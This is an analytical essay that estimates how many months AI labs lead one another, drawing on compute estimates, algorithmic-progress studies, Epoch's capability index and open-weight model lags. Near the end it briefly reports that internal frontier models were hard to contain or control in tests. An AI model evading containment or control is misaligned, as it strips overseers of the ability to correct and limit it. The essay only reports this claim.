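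Early reasoning models show how little compute a major advance can take. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute to teach it to reason, so the tenfold difference comes mostly from the base models.

The reinforcement learning itself took very little compute. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million answers, or 53 billion tokens if the average answer had 10,000. For each active parameter, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP and training on it takes about 6. With 37 billion active parameters, the total is 53 billion × 37 billion × 8, or about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than 1% of the compute for R1. The share of chip time would be higher, because chips run less efficiently when a model is generating text.

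A cheap final training run doesn't mean a small lab could have developed the model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of V3, R1's base model, but that figure left out the cost of earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

Reinforcement learning also becomes expensive as labs do more of it. OpenAI's graphs for o1 showed accuracy rising steadily each time the company multiplied the training compute. Three tenfold increases from R1-Zero's level would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the compute for all of R1, so a rival could know the recipe and still be unable to afford the compute.

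### Techniques that work better at scale

Some techniques save a larger share of compute the more compute a lab has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such techniques among those labs adopted between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers measured each advance by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs ten units of compute to reach some level of performance and a new one needs two, the gain is fivefold. They then trained small models at a range of sizes to see whether the gain changed with model size.

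For most techniques, the gain didn't grow with size. Better ways of adjusting a network's weights and keeping its internal numbers stable, for example, gave about the same modest gain at every size. The transformer was the main exception. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

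They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

- switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a gain of 352 times
- balancing model size and training text as DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommended gave 3.7 times
- all the techniques whose gain doesn't depend on scale gave 2.6 times together

Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400 (3,360 in the paper, before rounding). The two techniques whose gains depend on the amount of compute account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better techniques might have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips over the same period.

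In the paper's model, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as compute grows 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, while the advantage grows 2.2-fold. A lab with a tenth of the compute therefore gets less than half the gain from the same published technique.

Such techniques are also hard to recognise with little compute, because they might look useless in a small test or even make a small model worse. DeepSeek, for example, found that reinforcement learning barely helped its smaller general models. A lab with little compute that obtained a leaked technique of this kind might test it, see no benefit and discard it.

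The exact figures are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the result for 2023 extrapolates far beyond that size. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Its broader finding is more secure, because the transformer's advantage grew within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

### How many months is a tenfold gap?

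A simple model turns these gaps into time. It assumes that a model's capability depends only on effective compute, and that effective compute grows at a constant rate. A rival's delay is then the time the leader took to grow by the size of the gap:

months behind = 12 × ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that training compute for frontier models grew about fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold yearly improvement in techniques, this makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year. A rival with equal techniques and a tenth of the compute is about 10 months behind (12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(15)). A rival with equal compute but year-old techniques has a third of the effective compute, which puts it about 5 months behind.

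If distillation recovers a factor of 4, a tenfold compute gap shrinks to 2.5-fold, or about 4 months. The 4 is an illustrative value for Epoch's "several times".

These growth rates may be out of date. The threefold figure is an average for 2012 to 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct only 2.1-fold a year for the same period, alongside 4.1-fold growth in compute. But METR calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026. That can't be converted directly into a growth rate for techniques, so the "fast" row below uses an assumed tenfold yearly improvement. The last row shows the case where labs discover nothing new and only add compute.

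| Yearly growth (techniques × compute) | A tenth of the compute | Year-old techniques | Both | A tenth of the compute, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's rates: 3 × 5 | 10 months | 5 months | 15 months | 4 months |
| Slower: 2.1 × 4.1 | 13 months | 4 months | 17 months | 5 months |
| Fast: 10 × 5 | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 3 months |
| No new techniques: 1 × 5 | 17 months | 0 months | 17 months | 7 months |

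When techniques improve faster, a shortage of chips puts a lab fewer months behind the leader, because the leader makes a tenfold gain sooner. But outdated techniques become a greater disadvantage. If techniques improve tenfold a year, using year-old ones sets a lab back as much as having a tenth of the compute. A leading lab would then have much more reason to guard its secrets, and its rivals would have more reason to hire its staff.

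The last row matters if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, most of the measured progress in techniques came from using a few old ones with more compute. Fewer new techniques would then be arriving than the threefold rate suggests, and a poor lab's delay would be closer to 17 months than to 10.

The model treats a technique as equally useful at every scale, which is wrong for the transformer. It also ignores the time labs spend training an AI model and holding it back before release. And it applies a gap in total spending to single training runs, although a lab with less money can put a larger share of its chips into one run. The compute gap may also widen beyond tenfold, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy. With a 30-fold gap, the delay at RAND's rates would be 15 months.

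### How much is secret at all?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the labs' secret techniques were worth a large multiple of their compute. He wrote that open models had kept up because labs used to publish almost everything. Since the leading labs had stopped, he expected their techniques to get further ahead of public knowledge each year.

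If techniques become three times as compute-efficient each year, a lab that keeps its work secret for two years leaves its rivals needing nine times as much compute to match it. A thief who took all of its techniques would gain as much as from building a cluster nine times larger.

In *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck took nearly the opposite view, doubting that AI companies had much "secret sauce", since open-weight models were not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. Buck guessed that everything an employee of a frontier lab learns is about as useful for making AI safer as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The employees Buck asked gave a similar answer on average.

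That figure isn't an estimate of how much a rival lab would gain. Buck was interested in safety, and thought technical advances were the least important kind of inside knowledge for that purpose. A training detail that would save a competitor half its compute might be useless to a safety researcher.

Buck also gave examples of secrets that did matter. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, which is consistent with several labs discovering them independently. OpenAI was secretive about using reinforcement learning on chains of thought, though Buck had heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about it.

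The strongest evidence for Buck's view is that open-weight models are close behind the frontier. But Buck acknowledged in a footnote that the developers of these models probably used a lot of distillation, so their techniques may be further behind than their models.

Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four months, which in the lag model, at RAND's rates, corresponds to a gap of about 2.5-fold in effective compute. A lab with a tenth of the compute and equal techniques should have a tenfold gap, so something is making up a factor of 4. If distillation accounts for a factor of 4, the open labs' techniques are as good as the leaders', and the leaders gain little from secret techniques. If it accounts for a factor of 10, the open labs' techniques are about 10 months out of date, and Aschenbrenner is closer to the truth. Epoch's estimate of "several times" is too vague to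 show which is right.

Individual secrets can be valuable. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from ordinary models to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost more to run. Meta reported a similar saving when it rebuilt its pretraining with help from researchers from other labs, though Llama 4 was a weak starting point. But the main recipe for reasoning models was public 130 days after o1-preview came out, so even a secret this valuable can lose its value quickly.

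Aschenbrenner and Buck both expected secrecy to matter more in the future. A lab that pulls well ahead, perhaps because its own AI models speed up its research, would be under less pressure to release those models. If it kept them private, outsiders could not distil them. If open-weight models then quickly fell behind, that would suggest they had depended on the leading labs' model outputs.

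## Lead times measured across all released models

The cases described so far are unusual, because people rarely study ordinary releases in detail. Comparing the release dates and abilities of all notable models gives a better picture of what is typical. The most useful data for this comparison come from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How scores become months

Benchmark scores are hard to combine. Tests differ in difficulty, few models have taken all of them, and old tests stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The ECI deals with this using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that each model has one number, its capability, and each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. In symbols:

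expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch finds the values that best fit all known scores at once. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 would have an expected score of 50%, and a model with a capability of 157 would have one of 80%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, their expected scores would be 98.2% and 99.6%, so the two models would look almost equal to anyone who used only that benchmark.

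To convert points into months, one also needs the pace of progress. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so:

months = 12 × gap in points ÷ 14

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174, against 169 for the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At the ordinary rate of progress, 14 points a year, the 5-point gap equals about 4.3 months. This figure doesn't predict how long Anthropic will lead, and Fable 5.2 itself came out only 67 days after Astra.

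The result also depends on the assumed pace of progress. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate 5 points would take 10 months. If progress has recently sped up again, 4.3 months is too long. Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points above Epoch's trend line, which Epoch had fitted to models released up to June. Its score was at the very top of the trend's range for the next record, roughly 164 to 174. Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that this was only one data point.

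A model's score can change after its release. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave Astra 166 points, but by November its score was 169. Those three points correspond to about two and a half months. Lee also calculated separate scores by subject. Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

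### How long a model or a company stays in front

GPT-4 led for a year, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 104 days, from December 2024 to March 2025. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and around the start of July 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At least three more models have led since then: Claude Fable 5.1 from 1 September, GPT-6 Astra from 3 September and Claude Fable 5.2 from 9 November. None of them has led for longer than o1 did.

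"Changed hands" is slightly misleading, because a company often replaced its own model as the record holder. OpenAI did this three times between December 2025 and April 2026. Grouping the record holders by company gives much longer leads.

| Company in front | Model that took the lead | From | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
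| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 67 |
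| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Still ahead on 11 November |

The lead among public models has passed from one company to another ten times since Claude 3 Opus took it. The median time in the lead was 78 days. OpenAI had the highest-scoring public model for about three quarters of the time between February 2024 and November 2026.

Many of these leads were too small to mean much. Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, and Epoch's margins of error for the two models overlap almost completely. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top place. Epoch later estimated a 72% chance that Astra was the more capable of the two. So a company that "led" for eleven weeks may have been tied with a rival for much of that time.

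### Open-weight and closed models

Epoch AI first found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It later found a lag of four months for January to May 2026.

For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. This test is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew from four months to six.

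The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, or 6.9 months by the formula above. "Four months behind" and "seven months behind" can therefore both fairly describe the same models. A change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives figures for late 2026 from another index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. For each open model, Raschka counted the days since a public closed model first reached the same score.

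| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

The lags show no steady trend. They also depend on the measurement date, because after its release a model falls a day further behind each day, even if the leader doesn't improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka's release-day figures are therefore shorter than an average over every day, such as Epoch's.

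The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counting to that date gives a lag of only 52 days.

A gap in raw scores is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* reported that the best closed model's advantage over the best open one on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, fell from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. This is clear evidence that the gap in voters' preferences narrowed, but we can't convert the remaining 1.70% into months without knowing how quickly the leading score was rising.

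### The argument over Kimi K3

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, many people asked whether Chinese labs had caught up. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. At the time, GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for a week and Fable 5 for 37 days.

These results suggested a gap of weeks, but scaling01's estimates, given in the table, varied with the index used. "Nearest models" means the dates of the American record holders just below and just above Kimi K3's score. "Trend" compares smooth lines fitted to each country's best models.

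| Index | Lag by nearest models | Lag by trend |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

For the ECI, scaling01 had to use a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. Epoch later scored the model at 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). Those models came out 161 and 133 days before Kimi K3, which matches the estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

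The indexes disagree because they test different skills. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was very good at those. The ECI also draws on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that was seven months old. Moonshot's own selection of 35 benchmarks had no such test, and 24 of them covered vision or agent tasks. A mathematician would have seen a lag of more than half a year, but a company that builds web pages could reasonably have seen none, since Kimi K3 came first in that category.

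scaling01 preferred the ECI because it relies less on weights that someone chose by hand and takes account of how hard each test is. That is a good reason to use it for general capability, but it doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to choose and run the benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argued that every benchmark is a product of its era, so a single set will mislead anyone who applies it to models of all periods. They also wrote that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. On that view, open models came closer to the frontier between early 2025 and mid-2026, even though Epoch's average lag grew slightly.

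The argument resumed in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model scored 55 on a newer version of the Intelligence Index. Willison pointed out that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Fable 5.1, Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. But Kimi K3.1 Pro used 150 million tokens on the tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. A lag calculated from scores alone doesn't account for such differences in efficiency.

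### Government tests and time horizons

Hacking tests by AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies, give lags closer to the ECI's. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 161 days earlier. That suggests a lag of about five months, which is within AISI's range for open models and slightly shorter than the lag Barry found. None of these figures covers other skills.

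METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. This is more concrete than an index score. A model with a horizon of eight hours can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a working day.

According to scaling01, the length of the software engineering tasks a model can handle, called its horizon, doubles about every four months. The lag in months is then 4 × log₂(leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon). If a Chinese model could handle tasks a third as long as the best American model's, it would be about 6.3 months behind.

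Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time-horizon series sped up by 40% that October. A lag in months is a capability gap divided by the pace of progress, so it depends on which measure is used.

### Catching up is different from being behind

All the lags above measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. To plan ahead, a follower needs to know the forward-looking gap, scaling01's term for how long it will take to reach the leader's current level.

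The two measures can differ widely. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind by the first measure. But if Chinese models keep improving on their current trend, the first one as good as Claude Mythos Preview would not appear until March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

That forecast may already have failed. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which has an ECI score of 166, above scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview. However, Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot's models have done better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on the ECI. An ECI score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a fairer check.

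### Models that no index includes

These measures all date a capability from its public release. Epoch warns that leading labs don't always release their best models, so the gap between open and closed models may be longer than it estimates.

The table of leads shows OpenAI in front from December 2025 to June 2026, but Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. On that day the best public model was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.2, and Anthropic's best public model was at 155.0. If Mythos Preview was already at 161, Anthropic had a model about 5 points, or four months, ahead of any public model, while the index ranked the company second.

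This doesn't prove that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI internally. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, on 23 April and may also have had it working in February. The Mythos score is a rough estimate that scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 90% range of 158 to 166, and the version of Mythos in use in February may have been weaker.

Labs may now hold back more than they did then. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. According to the report, many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be safely released. This is good evidence of a large gap, because it concerns both companies and fits what they have published about their internal mathematics results. But without test scores, we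 can't convert "far more powerful" into a lead time in months.

A lab's private edge is the public lag plus the difference between how long the two labs held their models before release. Claude Opus 5.5 had matched GPT-6 Astra by 23 October, at most 50 days after Astra's release. If the lag was exactly 50 days, and OpenAI had Astra working for 150 days before release while Anthropic had Opus 5.5 working for only 20, OpenAI's private edge would have been 50 + 150 − 20 = 180 days.

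The gap between releases can also be longer than the actual edge if the second company is slow to release. Amazon published Ergo 175 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had a similar score. If Anthropic had Fable 5 working 20 days before its release, and Amazon spent 150 days preparing its finished model for release, Anthropic's edge over Amazon was 175 + 20 − 150 = 45 days. The holding times in both examples are invented because neither company has published the real ones.

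### Will leads grow?

The main argument that leads will lengthen is that a lab can use its best model to build the next one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down a great deal. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. If a lab kept such a model for its own use, rivals could not distil it or use it for their own research.

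Suppose a leader is 5 points ahead of a follower and both improve by 14 points a year, which puts the follower 4.3 months behind. Then the leader's private model doubles its pace to 28 points a year. Six months later the gap is 12 points, and the follower would need more than ten months to reach the leader's current level at its own pace. But the backward-looking lag, the usual headline figure, has risen only to 5.1 months because the leader gained those 12 points at the faster pace, so it barely reflects how much harder the lead has become to close.

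Critics doubt that better models alone will have such large effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) summarises JS Denain and Anson Ho's argument that predictions about automated AI research often rest only on models becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the promised technologies are to build. They were writing about technologies such as nanotechnology and fast spacecraft, but a similar objection applies to AI research itself, which also needs compute for experiments. Models failed to reinvent a training method in Epoch's October test, which supports this objection, but those models are a poor guide to what the labs' best models will do in 2027.

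Compute could widen some leads even if AI researchers achieve less than expected. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In the lag model from the previous section, a sevenfold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of about nine months at RAND's rates. But these are national shares, and a Chinese lab can rent computers abroad. They also can't explain one American lab's lead over another.

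More companies are now close to the frontier. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among labs, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI (now part of SpaceX), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google followed. Google then released Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with Fable 5.1 on the ECI.

The more rivals a lab has, the sooner one of them is likely to find any given technique. Suppose each rival would take 12 months on average, with the same chance of success every day. If they work independently, the first success comes after an average of 6 months with two rivals and 2 months with six. Real labs read the same papers and often try the same ideas, so each additional rival probably shortens the wait by less than this.

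AI speeds up followers' research as well. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on a test of writing fast code for AI chips, a skill that helps a lab with few chips run more experiments on each. Followers can also use the leaders' public models. If the leaders stop releasing their best ones, followers will have to work with weaker tools just as the leaders' own research speeds up.

The public record so far contains no sign that leads between companies are growing. Anthropic's lead of 86 days in the summer of 2026 and OpenAI's lead of 67 days in the autumn were far shorter than the three leads of about six to seven months that OpenAI had held since 2024. A lead is more likely to grow in what labs have but haven't released, and outsiders might see it only when a lab releases a model far above the trend. Fable 5.2 could be an early example, but we would need several such releases from the same lab to distinguish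 a widening lead from one good model.
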